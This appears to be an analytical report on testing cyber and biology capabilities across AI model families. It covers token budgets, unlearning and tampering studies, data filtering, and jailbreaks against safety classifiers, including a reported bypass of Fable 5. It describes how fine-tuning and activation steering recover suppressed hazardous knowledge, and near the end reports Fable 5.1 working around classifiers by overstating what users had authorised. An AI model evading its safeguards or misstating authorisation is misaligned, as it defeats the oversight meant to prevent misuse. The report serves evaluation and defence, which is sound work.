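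OpenAI's most open-ended cyber test, VulnLMP, suggests that extra searching may not be enough against hard targets. Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, following many leads in parallel. It found credible flaws but never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI attributes this to the model's judgement about which leads to pursue, not the breadth of its search. Repeated attempts mainly add breadth, so a sibling model with weaker judgement would probably gain little from them on such targets.

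### Simulated networks

The AI Security Institute gave Opus 5 a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, and noted that a higher limit would probably improve the results. The table combines the findings Anthropic and OpenAI published from the institute's tests. OpenAI didn't report the token budget for its models, so comparisons between the two companies' models are rough. A dash means neither company reported a result.

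| Simulation | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: attempts completed | 8 of 10 | Comparable to Opus 5 | Comparable to Opus 5 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life: furthest of 23 steps | 22 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Cooling Tower: attempts completed | None | None | 3 of 10 | – | – |

Doing Life is the simulation with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, and Cooling Tower is the industrial control system. An attacker who can start again cares most about the best attempt. On Doing Life, Opus 5's best attempt went one step further than any other model's, but a one-step lead in a single attempt could easily be luck. The furthest step also doesn't show how reliably a model gets there. Sol reached step 21 in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in only one.

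Sol didn't complete Doing Life in any of its ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to rule out a success rate that an attacker would find useful. A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts would still fail all ten in about one of every twenty such tests.

In April, Bathgate reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, yet by July the institute considered Opus 5's eight of ten comparable to Mythos Preview's performance. The institute may have retested Mythos Preview with a larger budget, or it may have allowed for the uncertainty in such small samples. We can't tell which without knowing the conditions of both tests.

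OpenAI reports no results from these simulations for Terra and Luna, the cheaper GPT-5.6 models. The evidence on them comes from OpenAI's own tests.

### GPT-5.6 at different effort levels

OpenAI plots each model's scores at several levels of reasoning effort instead of reporting a single score. Readers can therefore check whether a cheaper model in the same family, run at high effort, matches the flagship at low effort.

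One test has 63 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the model has to recover a hidden piece of text. OpenAI chose challenges that an older model, GPT-5.3 Codex, rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. Sol scored 96.7%. Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. All three passed OpenAI's threshold for high cyber capability. This was the first time OpenAI had rated any of its smaller models "High" in any of the risk areas it tracks.

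The models ranked in the same order on ExploitGym, where OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of tokens each model produced. Sol did best for a given number of tokens, Terra was close to GPT-5.5, and Luna was close to GPT-5.4. Giving Terra and Luna as many tokens as Sol therefore didn't close the gap. But they cost less to use, so an attacker with a fixed budget could buy more tokens from them. OpenAI estimates costs for some of its tests, and a plot of success against cost would be the most useful for judging the cheaper models.

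Higher effort settings don't always improve results, either. Mowshowitz notes several suggestions that Opus 5 can do better at lower settings than users might expect. A tester who tried only the highest setting could therefore miss the model's best performance.

Anthropic considers Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 in biology, partly because Opus 5 tends to do needless checks. thezvi objects that a competent user wouldn't let the model sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study, and would step in or try again. This is a good objection, because a weakness that a user can correct so easily offers little protection. But it would take another test to show whether Opus 5 would match Mythos 5 after the correction.

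### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

In July 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model that it fine-tuned from Gemini 3.5 Flash, an inexpensive general-purpose model, to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. Google drew on its database of more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities and over ten years of OSS-Fuzz results, according to *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026).

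The model runs inside CodeMender, Google's agent for code security. CodeMender calls the model several times to examine more of a program, then combines the findings into one report. With up to five calls per report, the system was competitive with much larger models on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. Google took the other models' scores from their developers' publications, so the test conditions may have differed.

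Google labels the CyberGym result "pass@1", which normally means success on the first attempt. The label is correct in that the system submits one final report. But a reader who saw only the chart could assume the model ran once, when it may have run five times.

The CyberGym result combines the effects of tuning and repetition. To separate them, a tester would need to score both the ordinary and the tuned model, each with one call and with five. Comparing the models at the same number of calls would show what tuning added, and comparing one call with five on the same model would show what repetition added. Popa and Flynn describe the CyberGym set-up only for the tuned model with up to five calls.

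Google's other tests give a better idea of the effect of tuning. Its Big Sleep team built a test of serious, hard-to-find flaws in complex software such as Chrome and Safari, and ran it without safeguards. Flash Cyber did much better than 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash. It also beat Claude Opus 4.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google expands Gemini with cheaper models and a bug-hunter* (2026). Flash Cyber also did much better than 3.5 Flash on Chrome flaws that Google hadn't made public, which the models couldn't have memorised from published reports.

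Google also labels these results "pass@1", so we can't be sure that each one involved a single call. The clearest comparison is a search for flaws in the V8 engine, because Google fixed the number of calls. Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed flaws, 17% more than the 47 found by ordinary 3.5 Flash, while Opus 4.6 found 36. Eight extra flaws in one comparison could be partly chance, but together with the Big Sleep and Chrome results, they make it likely that tuning had a real effect.

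The V8 search also suggests that tuning makes repeated calls more useful. Popa and Flynn write that Flash Cyber kept finding new flaws as the number of calls rose, whereas a basic model can keep finding the same one. If so, we can't infer how much five calls to ordinary Flash would help from the benefit of five calls to Flash Cyber.

Google limited Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners, but it offers customers CodeMender's basic abilities with generally available Gemini models. Evaluators should also test ordinary Flash with repeated calls, since customers can already use that combination.

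Most of Google's tests concern finding flaws, but in a two-hour session with Google's cloud security researchers, Flash Cyber also wrote an exploit. It found a memory flaw in a sensitive Google service, and its exploit worked every time despite two standard defences. This single example, chosen by Google, shows that a small model can go beyond finding flaws, but not how often it would succeed.

### The 3.8 successor

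Six weeks later, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to a group of trusted defenders. It scored 86.2% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SiliconANGLE. CyberGym doesn't require a working exploit, so the higher score doesn't show that the model is better at attacks than Mythos 5. Google says it prioritized patching over offensive skills such as exploitation. On CWE-Bench, an outside test of patching, the model scored 47.2% on the first attempt, compared with 47.8% for a leading competitor that cost much more.

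The effect of tuning is harder to isolate in this generation. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that the public and restricted models share a core, and credits cybersecurity training for some of that core's gains in coding and reasoning. Public 3.8 Flash therefore seems to have benefited from cyber training too, rather than having it withheld. The Cyber version also has looser safeguards, so if it outperforms the public version on a test with safeguards on, the difference could come from those safeguards as well as from any extra skill.

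Google also says that ordinary 3.8 Flash "works harder" than its predecessor, taking extra reasoning steps and using tools repeatedly. Its introductory price of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens is about 3% of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. But the model sometimes uses more tokens to get a better result, so a task can cost more than the price per token suggests.

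### What a report should disclose

A report should list each attempt's limits on turns, hours and tokens, the effort setting, and which limit the model usually reached first. If many runs ended at the time limit, the score may reflect the model's speed more than its skill. If the model usually stopped early, reminders or a different scaffold might raise its score.

Scores also depend on how many attempts the tester made and how it combined them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench challenges (64%) at least once, but its average success rate, which shows how reliable it was, was only 28%. Anthropic and OpenAI both report the percentage of capabilities captured on ExploitBench, but Anthropic combines three trials for each vulnerability and OpenAI combines five. Extra trials can raise the combined score but not lower it, so the companies' figures aren't directly comparable.

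The number of attempts can change which model comes first. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports results for 100 practice targets, mostly web applications, and lists each model's effort setting. In November 2026, Opus 5 led overall with 22 solved, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 21. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved the most on the first attempt, with 17. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved none, though refusals may have affected its score.

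A report should name the scaffold, list the kinds of tools the model had, and count every model call used to produce a final answer. It should also state whether the tester adapted the scaffold to one of the models. A report can include all of this without giving enough detail for someone to rebuild the scaffold.

A report should give the cost per success, calculated as the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. It should also give the success rate, since a model can have a low cost per success because it solves only the easy tasks. The lowest figure in BB Arena is $1.24 per solved target, for Hy4 Flash, which solved only nine targets. The most useful comparison between a flagship and its cheaper sibling gives the sibling's results both with the same budget per attempt and with the same total spending.

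## Testing whether further training brings the skill back

Giving a model extra time, tools and attempts tests what it can do with its existing weights. Someone who can change the weights can also train the model on the subject its developer suppressed. If the skill returns, an evaluator has to work out whether the training recovered knowledge the model still had or taught it something new. Recovery means the developer only hid the skill, while new learning means the suppression worked, although an attacker may still be able to teach the skill with little effort.

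### How to read a relearning curve

A relearning curve shows how a model's score on the suppressed subject changes during further training. The evaluator compares it with the curve of a model that never learned the subject. If the suppressed model's score jumps within a few training steps while the other model's climbs slowly, the suppressed model almost certainly kept much of the knowledge. If both scores rise at a similar rate, the suppression worked about as well as never teaching the subject.

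Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that doesn't need the comparison model. They collected largely unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't help predict the year of another, so a large rise in accuracy on the held-out facts must come from knowledge the model already had.

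Their definition of removal is strict. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different. Nobody can check this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger calculated a recovery rate:

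recovery rate = (unlearned model's score on held-out facts after retraining) / (original model's score on them after the same retraining)

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested on facts the model had learned in pretraining, the main stage of training on a huge body of text. That figure applies to versions in which unlearning had left other abilities largely intact. The rate would be above zero even if the facts were completely removed, because a model that knows nothing still gets 25% on four-choice questions by guessing. If the original model scores 60%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 42%.

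The results were different when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on invented people's birth years and then applied unlearning. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Testing with invented facts can therefore make unlearning look much more durable than it is on ordinary knowledge.

A low recovery rate on the held-out test doesn't prove that the facts were removed, because each fact could be hidden separately in the model, and retraining on some might not uncover the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other. Deeb and Roger point out that it doesn't work for an ability such as coding, because practice on some coding problems improves performance on the rest.

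### Early results on unlearning

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, the model on which Li and colleagues had introduced the method. Unlearning had cut the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on just ten examples unrelated to the tested knowledge raised it back to 61.6%. The score of a copy given refusal training instead of unlearning rose from 27.9% to 57.0%, so unlearning was no more durable than refusal training.

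Łucki and colleagues also restored the unlearned model's full score without any training, by altering its internal activity as it ran. This added nothing to the weights, so the knowledge must still have been there. But their attempts to read the answers from the model's intermediate layers did little better than chance, so Li and colleagues' probes could also have missed knowledge that remained.

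These results mainly concern biology. On the cyber questions, the original and unlearned models' scores were much closer before the further training, so there was less to recover and the results varied more.

### Tampering as an evaluation tool

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that evaluators should alter a model's weights or internal activity even if its users never could. They compare this to designing a building to bear several times its expected load. They collected 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, made with eight unlearning methods, and attacked each one in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six involving tampering. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions for some of the unlearning methods, along with a rating of the model's ordinary conversation before any attack.

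| Version of Llama-3-8B | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tampering attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

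Representation rerouting, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, withstood the prompts almost perfectly, but tampering brought back nearly all of the knowledge. An evaluator who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that it was gone. Tampering attack resistance was the only method that held up well, and it left a model that could barely hold a conversation. Sixteen or fewer training steps undid the others, and with six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. A model is unlikely to learn that much biology from scratch in one step.

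A developer that sells only chat access can also use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of how bad a future jailbreak might be. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. The five exceptions show that the estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 versions came from one base model, and most were snapshots of the same few training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests.

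### Newer unlearning methods

Later work has improved on these methods, but mostly against mild tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes an addition to unlearning that makes it harder to reverse. Training on sixty relearning examples raised the biology score of a model with standard unlearning to 63%, compared with 36% for a model with the addition. That is very little training, and an attacker could use far more. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that some well-known methods slowed relearning, but only when training took small steps. None prevented relearning once the researchers tried a wide enough range of step sizes.

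*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested on Google's Gemma 4 whether a developer's later training could accidentally undo unlearning. After ordinary fine-tuning, biology scores rose from 28.6% to 77.4% for a model whose unlearning used gradient difference, and from 29.2% to 60.8% for one that used RMU.

The same study proposes an alternative for models that contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The researchers moved hazardous knowledge into particular experts and removed those experts before delivering the model. When they fine-tuned the complete model and then removed the hazardous experts, the biology score rose only from 33.6% to 41.3%, because anything the model relearned about the subject went mostly into those experts. When they fine-tuned a model whose hazardous experts were already gone, as a customer would have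 to, biology scores ended up 9.6 to 20.2 points higher.

Knowledge can even come back without further training. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when a developer compresses a model to four bits per weight, a common way to make it cheaper to run. This compression rounds each weight to one of 16 values, which probably erases the small changes that unlearning made. A developer that sells a compressed version of a model therefore needs to test that version.

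### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A model that was never trained on the hazardous material has to learn it from scratch. This is why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training much better than unlearned ones. The longest attack on them used 305 million tokens of text on the withheld subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not improve the filtered models' biology scores, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of representation rerouting.

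Even so, 10,000 training steps is not a lot. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one of those long training runs would cost about $50 in computing time. The filtered models resisted that attack, so full recovery may cost more. Good training material could be the larger expense. Creating the WMDP questions and the accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and those cover only knowledge related to weapons work.

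O'Brien and colleagues measured how much filtered models gain from information supplied in the prompt by writing 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asking them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The weakness to supplied text may matter less than it seems, because an attacker who can find the right passage could read it themselves. A developer could also use it to serve trusted customers, by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library that only they can access.

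Filtering whole documents is crude, since a few sentences on a dangerous subject can appear in an otherwise harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

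Token filtering also made relearning slower. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data as a model unlearned with RMU. A document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, far less than the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for the same general approach. The two teams measured relearning differently, one by prediction of medical text and the other by questions about hazardous biology. Medicine probably also appears in many more ordinary documents than hazardous biology does, which makes it harder to filter out.

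### Absent skills that are cheap to teach

Maiwald and colleagues show that a model can lack a skill yet need little further training to gain it. They studied protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and trained them with and without viral proteins at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. When viral proteins were included, the largest model predicted the effects of mutations better than the smallest for both viral and non-viral proteins. The models trained without viral proteins got only 36% of that improvement on viral proteins but 99% of it on the rest, so the filter was well targeted.

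The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The computing time cost less than $80 for the largest model, about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model, and under 15 cents for each of the two smallest. The models had never been trained on these proteins, so this was new learning, but their earlier training on other proteins made it quick. The fine-tuning made them very slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

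These models do a much narrower job than a chatbot, and the team trained only one model in each configuration, so the amounts of retraining measured here don't carry over directly to models in a commercial family. The result does show why an evaluator should report how much training it takes to relearn the skill, as well as how that amount compares with what a model that never had the skill needs, because these filters would get a perfect score on the comparison alone.

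Researchers disagree about how model size affects relearning. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger filtered models needed more retraining, even as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as models grew. The results may differ partly because Maiwald's team trained models of every size on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford used more data for larger models. The protein results suggest that a small model could be much cheaper to retrain than a large one in the same family, even if the developer filtered the data for both the same way.

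Two other approaches go further than filtering. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with a training signal that pushes the model away from the unwanted subject during pretraining. This made relearning harder, but the experiments used medical text and models of up to about a billion parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to steer what a model learns about a subject into designated weights, which the developer then removes. This method resisted hostile fine-tuning better than traditional unlearning did, but made training somewhat less efficient. Methods of this kind could suit a model family particularly well because, as Maiwald and colleagues note, one training run can produce both a version with the hazardous skill for trusted users and a version without it.

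### The worst case for gpt-oss

Most of these studies used small research models. In August 2025, OpenAI ran a tampering test on a model it was about to release, gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can now download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system. They tested only the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, so the study provides no direct evidence about the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b.

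The team first used further training to cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for cybersecurity.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it answered questions it had previously refused and partly because its ability increased. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

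The cyber version hardly improved. Its score on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other ways of drawing out the skill added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in general agent work, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early. The original model hadn't refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help either.

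The same study suggests that halving the training data on a subject does much less than removing it. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology text from the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The comparison is loose because the two models also differed in other ways.

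OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" threshold in biology or cyber. This conclusion helped OpenAI decide to release the open model. But it depended on how capable the model was at the time, and agents have become much better since. By July 2026, OpenAI rated even Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, as High in both areas. An open model as capable as Luna would start from a far higher level before any retraining.

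### Why exploit writing is harder to withhold

A more recent paper, *CyberFactory* (2026), describes a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.5 trained on examples of security work. It solved 58.1% of the tasks on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 29.6% for ordinary Qwen 3.5 under the same conditions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber also found more flaws than the model it came from, though by a smaller margin. *CyberFactory* does not describe Qwen 3.5 as a suppressed model, so Qwen's improvement looks like new learning rather than recovery.

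It isn't clear why training helped Qwen so much when it had done so little for gpt-oss. The tests and training material were different. Another likely reason is that Qwen, the newer model, was already a competent agent and could use the security training, whereas gpt-oss kept failing at more basic things. If so, cyber training will become more effective as general-purpose models improve.

The size of the gain also supports withholding cyber training, since a model without that training evidently lacks some of the skill. But a developer can't filter out exploit writing the way it can filter out facts. A fact about a pathogen appears in a limited number of documents, and a model that has seen none of them can't work it out. Much of what an exploit writer needs comes from ordinary debugging, which no developer would remove from a coding assistant's training data.

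The filters are designed to detect knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained theirs to recognise medical content, and they acknowledge that some text improves a model's medical ability even though it contains no medical content. This didn't seem to matter much in medicine, but it could be most of the problem in cybersecurity, because the text that helps a model write exploits is often just code. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Exploit writing doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it takes some specialised knowledge and a lot of general skill.

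Filtering works only if a model learns little of the removed skill from the remaining data. It worked for the protein models because most of what they learned from other proteins didn't carry over to viral ones. General coding skill seems to carry over to exploit writing much better, since Opus 5 made progress without deliberate cyber training.

A user can also supply part of the method in a prompt. *CyberFactory* gave another open model, GLM 5.2, written guidance on analysing vulnerabilities. With the guidance, the model solved 46.5% of the tasks in 15-minute runs, compared with 43.3% in an hour without it. Filtered biology models have a similar weakness when they can read the missing facts, but here the user supplies a method.

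For the same reasons, relearning tests are harder to interpret for cyber skills. None of the filtering experiments above removed security material from pretraining and then tested exploit writing. An evaluator would need a comparison model that codes equally well but has had no security training. If the comparison model were worse at coding, the suppressed model would learn faster because it was the better programmer, and the evaluator could mistake new learning for recovery of a suppressed skill.

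### How the kinds of suppression compare

The evidence is much stronger for biology facts than for cyber skills, and the best results come from small models.

| Suppression | Effect of further training | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Disappears almost completely | Zephyr-7B (Łucki and colleagues); gpt-oss-120b (Wallace and colleagues) |
| Unlearning | Usually reverses within a few steps | Biology questions, mostly on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
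| Withheld training | Holds much longer, but the cost of teaching the material can still be low | Biology, medicine and proteins, on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Runtime safeguards | None while the developer runs the model; anyone with the weights can leave them out | Follows from how they work |

Distillation from an unlearned teacher, including Lee and colleagues' UNDO method, falls between unlearning and withheld training. Refusal training and unlearning may also differ in how easily further training undoes them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found safety training far more vulnerable than unlearning in its tests, but Łucki and colleagues saw little difference between them.

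### Which siblings need a relearning test

The test matters most for siblings with open weights, because their developers can't monitor what people do with them or recall the copies. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a single framework for testing many tampering attacks and defences, the best open models trail closed ones by only several months. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

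An open sibling's score after retraining should also be compared with the scores of other open models, because an attacker will start from whichever open model is most useful. Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained gpt-oss was only slightly better at biology than other open models available at the time. They hadn't retrained those models, and the difference would probably have been even smaller if they had.

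A developer that offers fine-tuning can screen customers' training data, but screening by topic isn't enough. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that harmless examples can bring back unlearned material if their sentences have a similar structure. Rejecting all such examples would turn away legitimate customers, so the developer should test the model after fine-tuning as well as before.

The test is also relevant to closed models in the family, because their weights could be stolen, but only if the developer suppressed the skill in the weights. For Claude Opus 4.7, a relearning test could show how much Anthropic's attempt to reduce cyber skills would slow a thief. The test would add little for Claude Fable 5, because it shares its weights with Mythos 5.

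## Testing jailbreaks and the models that take over blocked requests

Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could retrain the model or run it without classifiers, but everyone else has to get past its safeguards. When a developer suppresses a skill only with refusal training and runtime safeguards, the skill stays in the weights at full strength, so the public model is only as safe as those barriers. Evaluators have to test the barriers by attacking them, and also test any other model in the family that answers the blocked requests.

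### Two stages of screening

Anthropic screens cyber requests to Fable 5.1 in two stages, as it does for Opus 5. A probe monitors the model's internal activity, and a classifier then examines whatever the probe flags.

The system blocks a harmful request only if both the probe and the classifier catch it. If the probe flags a fraction r₁ of harmful requests and the classifier blocks a fraction r₂ of those, the system blocks r₁r₂ of all harmful requests. With rates of 99% and 95%, for example, it blocks 94%. False alarm rates multiply in the same way, so if the probe flags 5% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks a tenth of those, the system wrongly blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests. The classifier therefore reduces false alarms, but it can't catch harmful requests that the probe missed.

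Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and kept adding attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

The classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories, which Anthropic published after Fable 5's return in July. "Prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" includes exploit writing and penetration testing, which security professionals do legitimately every day. Fable 5 is meant to block both. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other models can already find, and "benign use" includes debugging and patching. Anthropic wants to allow much of this work, but it blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones to reduce the chance of missing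 a dangerous one. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Opus 5 has the same cyber classifier, except that it allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code, a task at which Opus 5 nearly equals the flagship. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5. Anthropic's argument that such searches mostly help defenders is less convincing for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

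### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Outside researchers had spent over 1,000 hours attacking its safeguards in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

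Three days later, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

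Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government over the next two weeks. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and no skill unique to Mythos.

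On 26 June, the government let some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

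The 99% figure applies to one known technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise, so it gives little indication of how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. The comparison with weaker models is better evidence that the incident was minor, though it covers only what the Amazon researchers got the model to produce.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 sends it to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. For this kind of request, the user may therefore get a similar answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request.

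### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge the severity of Amazon's finding. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
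- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

If the first score is 0, the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but today it would rate 0 because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

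The scale therefore measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools already available, including other AI models. As a developer's cheaper models improve, the same jailbreak of its flagship will get a lower rating, even though attackers have access to more skill overall. Rating jailbreaks this way is reasonable for deciding which one to fix first, but a series of low ratings doesn't show that the whole model family is safe.

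### What testers got past the safeguards

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and the AI security company Gray Swan to attack the cyber safeguards on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The three companies tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, but Anthropic expects the results to hold for the released model.

| Model | Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | Completed one task, with prompts specific to that task |
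| Opus 5 | 10a Labs | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker | Completed no tasks |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 150 automated attempts per task | Completed no tasks |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with help from a weaker model |
| Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
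| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | Automated attacks on 24 code scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits; useful answers to two questions |

These are good results for the safeguards, but failed attacks don't prove that later ones will fail too. If an attacker's attempts are independent, 150 failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 2%, which might be high enough for an attacker who could keep trying unnoticed.

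The four exploits that involved Fable 5.1 show a limit of testing one model at a time. According to Anthropic, a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps in each exploit. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own. This is plausible because the testers were reproducing exploits for publicly documented flaws, but Anthropic doesn't report a comparison. A tester could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same amount of human help, without Fable 5.1.

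To test refusal training alone, Anthropic turned off the additional safeguards and gave its models 61 malicious requests, ten times each, in its coding agent, Claude Code. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each refused 90.7%, and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. Opus 5 failed to refuse about one time in six, so its protection relies heavily on the classifiers. Refusal rates did not track price, since the much cheaper Sonnet 5 refused as often as Mythos 5.

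A model can also get around safeguards without being asked to. While monitoring its own staff's use of its models, Anthropic found rare cases in which Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Tests that cover only malicious users would miss these cases.

### Different protection for Sol, Terra and Luna

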